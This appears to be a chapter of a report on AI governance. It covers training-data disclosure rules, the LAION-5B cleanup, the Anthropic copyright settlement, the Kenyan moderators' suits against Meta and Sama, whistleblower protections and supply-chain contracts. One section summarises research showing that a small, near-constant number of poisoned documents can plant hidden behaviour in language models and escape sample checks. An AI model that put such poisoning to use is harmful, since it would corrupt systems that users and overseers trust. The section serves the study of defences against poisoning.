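The AI Act's public summary of training content is compulsory even for open-source developers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain:

| Source of data | What the provider must reveal | What it may leave out |
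|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of large ones, meaning more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type | Names of smaller ones |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether it used any, and whether it was text, images, video or audio | The licensors and their works |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
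| Websites the provider scraped | Names of its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), dates of collection, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | Most domains, and all individual works |
| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which kinds of service | The amount from each service |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it; a description of other models | The generated material |
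| Other sources, including material that data workers label | A description in words | Who did the work, and on what terms |

The summary gives the total amount of data only in broad ranges; the middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources. A novelist cannot learn from the summary whether a developer used her book, and the AI Office will not check individual works. The Commission only recommends that providers answer rights-holders who ask about unlisted domains.

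Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no public summaries of training content from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) lists 39 summaries found by 7 August, including some from most of those companies. The summaries' average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

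A low grade does not prove a breach, because the researchers chose the weight of each of their 242 criteria and counted optional fields as if they were compulsory. A summary can also earn a high grade without disclosing much. Bria AI's summary received an A for usefulness, but it described only licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail.

No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most said they had used datasets such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not specify the dated version, so nobody can look up which pages it included.

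The companies that received the AI Office's first requests about missing summaries had also stayed out of its informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, not 29 August.)

### California's disclosure law

The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (AB 2013, 2024) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released since the start of 2022 and are available to Californians, and it has no compute threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that it also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use. A hospital group that fine-tuned a chatbot for the public might therefore have to describe its data in California, even if its fine-tuning fell far below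 the EU's one-third test for becoming a provider.

Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their websites, which must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. California's statute thus requires more than the EU template, which lets a provider keep its licensors' names secret. But PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures were broad descriptions that gave no details of particular datasets.

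The statute gives them room to do so. The lawyer Warrington Parker points out that it does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a legislative committee expected in its analysis that the statute would be enforced through California's unfair competition law. Someone would then have to sue and persuade a court that a summary was too vague to comply.

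### Licences and removal orders

Developers usually pay the owner for a licence, but the terms are normally private. Licensing suits a newspaper group with a large archive better than a blogger with 40 posts, because developers could not negotiate with every owner separately. Curl and Rozenshtein describe the legal scholar Johan Axhamn's proposal for extended collective licensing, in which one organisation would license works on behalf of a class of owners and distribute the money. To pay owners according to use, the organisation would need to know which works each developer had used.

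European law, by contrast, lets developers copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. The European Commission has asked for views on possible changes, including a central register of opt-outs, independent audits and stricter record-keeping. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) also lists a presumption that a developer used a work unless the developer provides evidence that it did not.

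Such a presumption would help with a difficulty in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The opinion does not bind the court, but it shows how much can depend on information only the developer has.

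An authority can order a developer that has used data unlawfully to remove the data, retrain the model without it or delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission used deletion, the strongest of these remedies, in a 2021 settlement that required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition algorithms developed with deceptively obtained photographs. The public learns about the misused data from such an order, but not necessarily about anything else in the dataset.

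Removing a file from a dataset does not change models already trained on it, because training spreads the file's influence across the parameters. Retraining without the file is the surest way to remove that influence, but it is expensive. Removing even one book this way from the 405-billion-parameter model discussed earlier would mean repeating the whole 34-day run on 32,000 H100s.

### LAION-5B

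LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the LAION-5B dataset in 2022. It contained about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image. LAION did not distribute the images, so developers had to download them from the original sites. Stability AI and its partners used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He looked for child sexual abuse material by comparing likely entries with databases of digital fingerprints of known images, and by searching for similar entries. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, or about one in every 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

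LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel's report came out, and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION said in its announcement, *Releasing Re-LAION 5B*, that child-protection organisations had helped it remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's partners had confirmed. Many of the links had probably already stopped working.

LAION, the publisher, was easy to reach and acted quickly, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. Holders of those copies could compare them with the new version and delete the links that LAION had removed. Reissuing the dataset also did not change existing models. Thiel recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 if they lacked safeguards. The AI company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August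 2024, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### The authors' suit against Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* of 23 June 2025 describes how the company built its library. Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million copies of books from pirate sites, and it also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

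Alsup considered each use separately under "fair use", the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled that training language models on the authors' books was fair, as was scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought. He did not extend fair use to the pirated copies Anthropic kept in its central library. Anthropic could therefore be liable for how it acquired a book even if training on that book was lawful. A public summary that listed only "books" among the training data would not show how they were acquired.

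The authors and Anthropic announced a settlement in September 2025, and Alsup gave it preliminary approval on 25 September. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so the company could in theory have owed about $72 billion.

The list of works was much shorter than the 7 million downloads, partly because many files were duplicates and the settlement covered only books with a timely US copyright registration. Authors without a registration received nothing. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to delete or retrain any model. The settlement covered only past conduct and left authors free to sue over what the models produce.

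The authors could collect from Anthropic because it was an identifiable company with money and the lawsuit forced it to hand over internal records. They had much less chance of collecting from the people who ran the pirate sites. Alsup's view of training does not bind other judges. Two days after his ruling, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for the company on the evidence before him but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful.

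### Secret mixtures and synthetic data

Both cases depended on evidence that outsiders seldom have. Thiel could search LAION-5B because anyone could download it, and the writers who sued Anthropic obtained its records through the court. Developers normally keep their final data mixture secret because the choice and proportion of sources can give them an advantage over competitors. A regulator could demand confidential access. However, a file, unlike a chip, can have identical copies elsewhere, and the regulator would still need some way to confirm that the files it received were the ones the developer had used.

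Synthetic data makes the origin of training material harder to trace, even when the developer cooperates. Suppose a company trains one model on a pirated novel, has it write a million short stories, and trains a second model on those stories. A search of the second model's dataset would not find the novel, although the novel may have influenced the stories. If a court ordered the company to delete the first model and the pirated file, the second model would remain.

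The EU template is meant to preserve this connection by requiring providers to name any model on the market that produced their synthetic data, and to link to that model's own summary where one exists. There may be no summary to link to, because models released before 2 August 2025 do not need one until August 2027. If the model that produced the data never reached the market, the provider must describe that model's training data only to the extent that the provider knows it and the information is needed to protect people's rights or prevent evasion.

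### Corrupted documents and the limits of sampling

An inspector with access to a whole dataset could not read all of it, but might check a random sample. This works for faults that affect a fixed share of the data, such as errors in 5 per cent of the captions. It works badly for data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to change how a model behaves.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that the number of corrupted documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed small and nearly constant across these sizes, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. Their largest model was far smaller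 than the 405-billion-parameter example, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

If it does hold, inspectors will need larger samples as datasets grow. When an inspector checks a share *s* of the documents and *k* of them are corrupted, the chance of drawing at least one corrupted document is about 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The figures below assume 100 corrupted documents, a number chosen only for illustration:

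| Documents in the dataset | Documents checked | Chance of drawing a corrupted one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 | 63 per cent |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 63 per cent |

Under the older assumption, the larger dataset would have needed 10,000 corrupted documents, and checking 100,000 documents would have been as effective as before. An inspector who happens to sample a corrupted document must still recognise it as harmful, and it may look like any other page.

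Thiel avoided the sampling problem in LAION-5B by searching for matches to images that child-protection organisations had already identified. No comparable list exists for newly written poisoned documents. A developer can reduce the risk by recording the source of every document and scrutinising more closely any pages that strangers can edit. It would still need to test the finished model for behaviour that the data checks had missed.

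## Labour: data workers and laboratory staff

A developer can record the source of every document in its training data without recording who labelled it. The EU's public summary of training content does not require developers to disclose who did that work or what they earned.

The first reason to make labour a unit of governance is that building an AI system can harm the people who do the work. Suppose a contractor's staff spend a year reading accounts of child abuse so that a chatbot will learn to refuse requests for such material. Some of them could develop post-traumatic stress disorder, even if the chatbot never harms a user or is never released. An inspector who examined only the finished model, or how customers used it, would miss this harm.

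### Labelling, rating, expert writing and moderation

Data work includes several jobs:

- Labellers describe raw material for a model, for example by drawing a box round each pedestrian in a photograph or marking a passage as violent.
- Raters score or compare a model's answers, often against long written instructions.
- Expert writers, such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, write difficult questions in their own fields, along with correct answers and marking schemes.
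- Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Their main task is to protect the platform's users, but their decisions can also serve as training examples for software that detects harmful posts.

Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that data work accounts for up to 80 per cent of the time spent on an AI project. That figure may not hold for language models, which learn mostly from unlabelled text.

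Some data workers are independent contractors who do small tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are employees of outsourcing centres, often in countries with lower wages and weaker labour laws. Technology companies also use contract labour in their data centres. A 2021 report estimated that Google had 130,000 to 150,000 temporary, vendor and contract workers, more than its full-time staff.

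### Pay along the chain

The client agrees a price with a contractor, and the contractor decides how much of it to pay workers. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the Kenyan workers who labelled the data took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. On those figures, the workers received 11 to 16 per cent of the price. Sama replied that the rate also had to cover its buildings, managers and quality checks.

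Each extra layer of subcontracting can lower wages. Bansal (2025), in *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, described the raters who check answers from Google's AI products. Raters hired directly by the contractor GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, according to workers, while those who did the same job through a further layer of contractors earned $18 to $22. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

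Data workers in richer countries can also be poorly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance. The union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity ran the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample, so these figures may not represent the whole workforce.

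Outsiders have trouble checking wages because many companies keep their suppliers' names secret. Muldoon and colleagues add that AI vendors may hide from their customers how much of the work humans do.

### The moderators' lawsuits against Sama and Meta

*In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Facebook's owner, Meta, was the client, and Sama hired and paid the moderators. The lawsuits that followed concern Facebook posts rather than Sama's labelling for OpenAI, but both kinds of work raise the same central question of whether a client is responsible for what happens in its contractor's office.

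Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged poor working conditions and irregular pay, and said he had lost his job for trying to form a union. Meta asked Kenya's labour court to remove it from the case, arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction. Justice Jacob Gakeri refused in February 2023 because it was too early to strike out the claim (JURIST, *Kenya Employment and Labour Court rules allows former Facebook moderator to continue*, 2023).

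A larger group sued the following month. Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) counts 43 moderators in that case, while reports of the later appeal count 185. The moderators said that Sama had dismissed them and that Majorel, which took over the moderation contract, had refused to consider them for the same jobs. Meta replied that it had no activities in Kenya and was not their direct employer. It also argued that Kenyan law could not apply to foreign corporations, according to court documents quoted in NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*.

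Settlement talks failed in October 2023. That December the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt, according to the legal website Conflict of Laws.

On 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the moderators' treatment. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* notes that the judges also overturned an order that had suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on their salaries until the case ended, which left them without that income while they waited for a trial.

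Progress since then has been slow. allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reports that Justice Nduma Nderi postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026. In April the court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about a sworn statement she had made for the company. This order only moved the case to its next stage, although the headline of allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* suggests a final victory.

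The group's case returned to the labour court on 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists allegations including human trafficking, forced labour, union-busting and deliberate harm to mental health, and says the court has not yet established any of them. More than four years after Motaung sued, the Kenyan courts have not decided whether a client is liable for its contractor's treatment of workers.

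The moderators want $1.6 billion, or more than $8 million each. Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, and Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have sued both companies for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each.

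Sama had meanwhile stopped moderating content but kept labelling AI data for Meta. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Meta ended that work in April 2026 and Sama gave notice of 1,108 redundancies. Even if the moderators win, a judgment against Sama alone might be worth little, because few contractors could pay $1.6 billion.

### Kenya's outsourcing bill

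A bill before Kenya's parliament could change who is liable for future claims. Its sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, published it in November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling. He told Kenyans.co.ke that the bill would make the country more attractive to investors. In December, President William Ruto told representatives of Sama that "we have changed the law" and that nobody would take them to court again, although parliament had not yet passed the bill.

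The 2024 text would not have protected Sama in that way. The law firm Spencer West's *Legal Alert* explains that an outsourcing company would be responsible for any employment claim its workers brought, and could not defend itself by arguing that someone else had benefited from their work. The bill would also recognise these companies' remote workers as employees, which could help people who label data at home.

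The amendments might benefit clients. Business groups argued that responsibility should stay largely with the outsourcing company, while technology workers wanted companies that control or benefit from the work to share it. The National Assembly passed the amendments on 19 August 2026, and Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) interprets them as freeing Meta and other clients from liability in practice. That may overstate their effect, since a law can make a contractor liable without excusing its client. Judges would have to decide whether only the contractor was liable.

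The bill was still waiting for Ruto's signature in late September. KBC's *Ruto assents to six Bills on Public Finance, Pensions and Social Protection* did not list it among those he signed in November, though he could have dealt with it separately. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, told the Kenyan newspaper Nation that a win against Meta could make technology companies liable for wrongdoing inside their subcontractors' facilities. That precedent would matter less if the new law shielded companies from such liability.

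A separate Kenyan ruling allows outsourced workers to join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It complained that workers have to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits stays uninvolved (Ngugi 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

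### Due diligence law

Due diligence laws give the client a duty of its own, so it does not matter who signed the employment contract. A company must look for harm in its supply chain, try to prevent it, and help to put right any harm it has caused or contributed to. For a developer that buys labelling, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the developer would do |
|---|---|
| Identify | Find out which contractors and subcontractors do the work, what they pay, and how much disturbing material their staff see |
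| Prevent | Pay a price that allows for decent wages, limit daily exposure, and give workers a way to complain to the developer directly |
| Remedy | Help to pay for treatment, compensate workers for lost wages, or press the contractor to reinstate someone it dismissed for organising |

The duty is to take suitable steps, so a developer that took them could comply even if a worker became ill. A developer that never asked what its contractor paid could be in breach before anyone sued. Ending the contract does not count as a remedy, since it can leave the affected workers without treatment or a job.

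The European Union adopted its corporate sustainability due diligence directive in 2024 and narrowed it sharply in early 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people they employ. An American laboratory with 1,200 employees would therefore be covered if it sold enough in the EU, but a European laboratory of the same size would not be, whatever its sales. Most labelling contractors are too small to be covered, although a covered client would have to examine their work.

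Companies do not have to comply until July 2029. National authorities will be able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the amendments removed an EU-wide rule on compensation, so injured workers will have to rely on national law. The amendments also restrict when a company may ask smaller suppliers for information. A client can therefore have good reason to suspect low pay several layers down its supply chain but limited means of confirming it.

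### The platform-work standard

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, has been negotiating a global standard for people who find work through digital platforms. At its June 2025 conference, governments, employers and unions chose a convention, which binds only the countries that ratify it, accompanied by a non-binding recommendation. They put the final text on the agenda for June 2026.

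The 2025 draft covers work done online as well as work in a particular place, such as food delivery, so it would cover someone who labels images on Mechanical Turk. It probably would not cover a salaried moderator in an outsourcing office, unless the employer itself organised the work as a digital platform. That moderator would depend on ordinary labour law, which may not help employees hold the client responsible. The draft therefore covers an important part of data work but would not have settled the dispute over Sama.

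### Working conditions and the quality of data

If better working conditions produced better data, developers would have their own reason to pay for them. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from small online tasks.

Mason and Watts, in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), paid Mechanical Turk workers different rates to put traffic-camera images in order and to solve word puzzles. Workers who were paid more did more tasks but were no more accurate. Ho and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), found that bonuses for good work improved proofreading, where extra effort finds more mistakes. Tying pay to quality may therefore improve work more than raising pay does, at least for short tasks.

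Paying workers by the piece also gives them a reason to hurry. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. Developers paying for human judgement may therefore get a model's output instead. The experiment did not vary pay, so it cannot show whether higher pay would have prevented this.

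None of these studies followed people who spent months looking at violent material. It is reasonable to expect exhausted or traumatised moderators to make more mistakes, but the case for protecting them does not depend on whether they do.

### Labour rules and catastrophic risk

A law guaranteeing every moderator a counsellor would not stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, so anyone who judges governance mainly by whether it prevents disasters will give labour rules a low priority.

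However, laws on catastrophic risk are just as little use to moderators. Such risk is the focus of the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's also treats some smaller injuries as critical safety incidents, but only when they result from events such as a loss of control over a model or unauthorised access to its weights. The Kenyan moderators describe psychological injuries that built up over months of work, and those laws would not apply even if a court accepted all their claims. The two kinds of rule deal with different harms, and a legislature can pass both.

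The objection is weaker for a developer's own staff, who may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous.

### Scarce talent in the laboratories

Muldoon and colleagues describe talent as a bottleneck in the supply chain because only a handful of people have industry-leading expertise in machine learning. The largest companies offer these people more than $1 million, and chief executives sometimes contact them personally.

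Researchers who move take years of knowledge with them. Civil liberties limit how far a government can control them, so it can attract researchers more easily than it can stop them from leaving.

Scarcity also gives laboratory staff bargaining power that moderators lack. Muldoon and colleagues point to Google and Amazon employees who protested against their companies' contracts with the Israeli state. Data workers have organised too, but many are on short contracts, and their employers have less public reputation to protect than Meta does. Laboratory staff do not always use their power to push for caution. In 2023, for example, OpenAI employees threatened to resign unless their chief executive was reinstated.

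### Whistleblowers

Employees can also tell a regulator things that outside tests would not find, such as that managers ignored a worrying result. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. Confidentiality agreements also kept the signatories from speaking publicly.

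California's SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may report to the state attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with power to investigate. The developer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them.

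Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and, as a rule, quarterly updates to their officers and directors. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

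This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a recruiter at the same company might not. A data worker at an outside contractor would not qualify, even after weeks of drawing dangerous answers out of a model. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law.

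The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in this respect because it protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, so it could protect a rater in Dublin who reported that a developer had hidden a serious incident. It would be less useful to a rater in Nairobi, because an EU court could hardly make a Kenyan contractor reinstate someone. It would not help a worker whose only complaint was low pay, because the AI Act does not regulate pay.

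Staff can also act together in public, as AI company employees did in July 2026 with the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Signatories do not need to reveal a secret or prove a breach, and an employer finds it harder to dismiss many scarce specialists than one. But SB 53's whistleblower clause protects reports to the authorities and within the company, so it would not cover an employee merely for signing a public letter.

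## Contracts: duties and information between organisations

A researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a model can report it to the developer's managers or to the state. The firms that have built products on that model will learn of the fault only if the developer tells them, and the developer's duty to tell them often comes from a contract.

A rule that takes contracts as its unit governs the duties and information that pass between two organisations. It might require a supplier to warn its customers before changing a model, or a customer to report faults to the supplier. Suppose a developer knows that its model often misreads handwritten doses but does not tell a hospital that uses the model to read handwritten prescriptions. An inspector who visited only one of them could miss the danger, because the developer has properly recorded the weakness and the hospital has bought the tool for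 a sensible purpose. A contract can also bind a foreign supplier that no national regulator could easily visit, because a supplier that wants the sale has to accept the terms.

### AI as a continuing service

Companies once bought most software as a finished copy and ran it themselves. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a different arrangement for AI, in which the provider keeps the model on computers it controls, the customer's program sends it data, and the customer pays for each request. The two firms stay connected for as long as the product is in use, and the provider can change the model, alter its terms or withdraw the service at any time.

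The chain may differ from one request to the next. A video system might call a second company's facial recognition service only if a first service detects a face, so nobody can list all the firms involved until the system has produced its result.

Each firm controls its own part of the supply chain, and usually none controls all of it. Cobbe and colleagues therefore think that examining organisations one at a time misses much of what produces an outcome. They hold some firms more responsible than others, since the model's provider may largely determine the outcome, while a company that only hosts a website may have no effect on it.

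They have little faith in contracts as companies now write them. A large provider has many customers and depends little on any one, while a small customer may be unable to run its product without the provider. The provider can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it terms that disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when customers use the service. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum noticed that software vendors claimed strong property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for the effects. A provider that runs the model itself has far more control over it than those vendors had over a program on a disk.

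### The accountability horizon

According to Cobbe and colleagues, a firm can see only a step or two along the supply chain, a limit they call its accountability horizon. The firm generally knows its direct partners and may know theirs, but it often knows nobody further away.

Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool with four components. If a different firm supplies each one, their views of the chain look like this:

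| Firm | What it does | Firms it knows with a one-step view | With a two-step view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turns scanned CVs into text | B | B, C |
| B | Picks out jobs, dates and qualifications | A, C | A, C, D |
| C | Scores the applicant | B, D | A, B, D |
| D | Sells the hiring tool to employers | C | B, C |

Suppose A updates its software, which then starts to misread dates on some foreign CVs. Applicants who have never been out of work appear to have gaps of several years, C's model gives them low scores, and employers reject them. D may notice the low scores but has never heard of A. A does not know that anyone uses its software for hiring, so it has no particular reason to test the software on foreign CVs. A proper risk assessment would need to cover both how the software works and where people use it, and in a chain like this no firm knows both.

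The four firms have three contracts between them. Each contract could require the supplier to announce changes and to put the same requirement in its contracts with its own suppliers (a flow-down clause). A's warning could then reach D even though the two firms do not know each other, but only if every firm in between passes it on. If A, B and C each passed on nine warnings in ten, D would receive about 73 per cent of A's warnings (0.9³). At the same rate, the last firm in a chain of ten would receive about 39 per cent of the first firm's warnings.

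D might try to protect itself by buying a second score from another company and comparing the two. If that company also relies on A, both scores will contain the same error, and their agreement will falsely reassure D. Hopkins and colleagues call such connections "hidden interactions" and expect more of them as chains grow.

### How explanations lose accuracy

Firms can easily copy a warning, but other kinds of information change as firms combine them. To study this, Hopkins and colleagues modelled a supply chain as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and each arrow leads to something built from it. They imagined a law requiring the seller of a hiring tool to explain every decision the tool makes, and asked how accurate the seller's explanations would be if it had to assemble them from its suppliers' explanations.

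The explanations in their study show how much a result would change if each input changed slightly. For a model *g* and an input *z*, the explanation is the set of numbers *W* that makes this approximation as accurate as possible on average:

g(z + δu) ≈ g(z) + Wᵀu

Here *u* is a random change to the inputs and *δ* sets its size. LIME, a popular method, estimates *W* by altering the input many times and recording the model's outputs.

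A firm that cannot test its suppliers' models this way can instead multiply the effects that the suppliers report. Suppose B reports that each extra year of experience on a CV adds 0.8 years to the figure it sends C, and C reports that each extra year in that figure raises its score by 0.5 points. The estimated effect of a real extra year is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. If both reported figures are 10 per cent too high, their product is 21 per cent too high, and a third such figure would raise the error to 33 per cent.

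Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Even so, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. For a chain of *d* components in a line:

final error ≤ Kᵈ⁻¹ × (first supplier's error) + L × (1 + K + … + Kᵈ⁻²)

"Error" means the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true explanation. *K* and *L* depend on how noisy each firm's estimates are and how strongly the models respond to their inputs. If *K* is 2, the first supplier's error can grow eightfold over four components and 128-fold over eight. If *K* is below 1, the inherited error shrinks, so long chains are not always unreliable. The proof also assumes that each firm's errors are random and average out to zero. This would not hold if a supplier biased its explanations to make its product look better.

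They then simulated chains of small neural networks and compared each assembled explanation with one made by someone who had access to the whole system. The two agreed less as the chains grew longer and as each component drew on more suppliers. The assembled explanations also made decisions harder to overturn, because a rejected applicant who followed one would have to change more about their application than someone who followed the full-access version.

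The simulation used tiny networks and artificial data, so it cannot show how inaccurate a real hiring tool's explanations would be. D could also feed altered CVs into its own tool and watch how the final result changes. LIME can need hundreds or thousands of queries to explain one decision, and Hopkins and colleagues assume that firms would avoid the cost. At 500 queries, with three upstream services charging for each, D would pay for 1,500 calls to explain one rejection. A contract that gave D cheap test queries might therefore help applicants more than one that required every supplier to write its own explanation.

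### Fairness choices upstream

A customer may also be unable to undo decisions its supplier made during training. In their second study, Hopkins and colleagues trained base models to meet a particular definition of fairness, fine-tuned them for a new customer, and measured what the customer could still achieve.

They used Waterbirds, a collection of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background stood in for a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the result. Training minimised this sum:

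prediction error + α × unfairness

A larger *α* puts more weight on fairness. They varied it for the base model and again in fine-tuning, and used three definitions of fairness. The first requires the model to give both groups positive results at the same rate, the second requires equal false positive rates, and the third requires equal false positive and true positive rates.

Across more than 10,000 trained models, a stronger constraint on the base model worsened the customer's trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The supplier's definition of fairness affected that trade-off more than the customer's own definition did. The study also shows theoretically that a customer can undo the supplier's constraint, but doing so compromises the customer's other aims.

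Fine-tuning in this experiment changed only the last layer of the network. A customer that could retrain more of the model might have more freedom, so access to the weights is worth negotiating for. Hopkins and colleagues stress that their result is not an argument against making base models fair, because customers also inherit a supplier's choice to ignore fairness. A customer should ask about these choices before signing a contract, but a supplier's promise that its base model is fair does not guarantee that the customer's product will be.

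### Which firm should have which duty

Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes four principles for dividing duties: transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability. Applied to the misread dates, they might give this result:

- Transparency: A tells B which kinds of CV it has tested, and the information travels down to D.
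- Efficacy: A corrects the software, because only A can. D compares rejection rates for foreign and domestic applicants, because only D and its customers have the results.
- Incentivisation: A loses part of its fee if it leaves a reported fault uncorrected.
- Accountability: each firm keeps enough records for a regulator to find out which of them failed to do its part.

Brown also wants firms to pass information up the supply chain, so that a firm that notices a problem can tell the supplier best placed to fix it. This matters especially under the United Kingdom's policy of regulating how AI is used, because the firm that supplies the finished product may be a small business without the power or access to correct a fault in someone else's model.

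### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

European legislators have turned some of these duties into law. Article 25 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, which include most tools for selecting job applicants, and it takes effect with the other rules on such systems, mostly from December 2027. The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties, such as managing risk, keeping technical documentation and checking that the system conforms to the Act. Another company takes over that role if it does any of three things:

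| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A recruitment agency sells D's tool under its own brand |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | An employer retrains D's tool to score video interviews |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | An employer sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants |

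In the first case, the two companies may divide the duties differently by contract.

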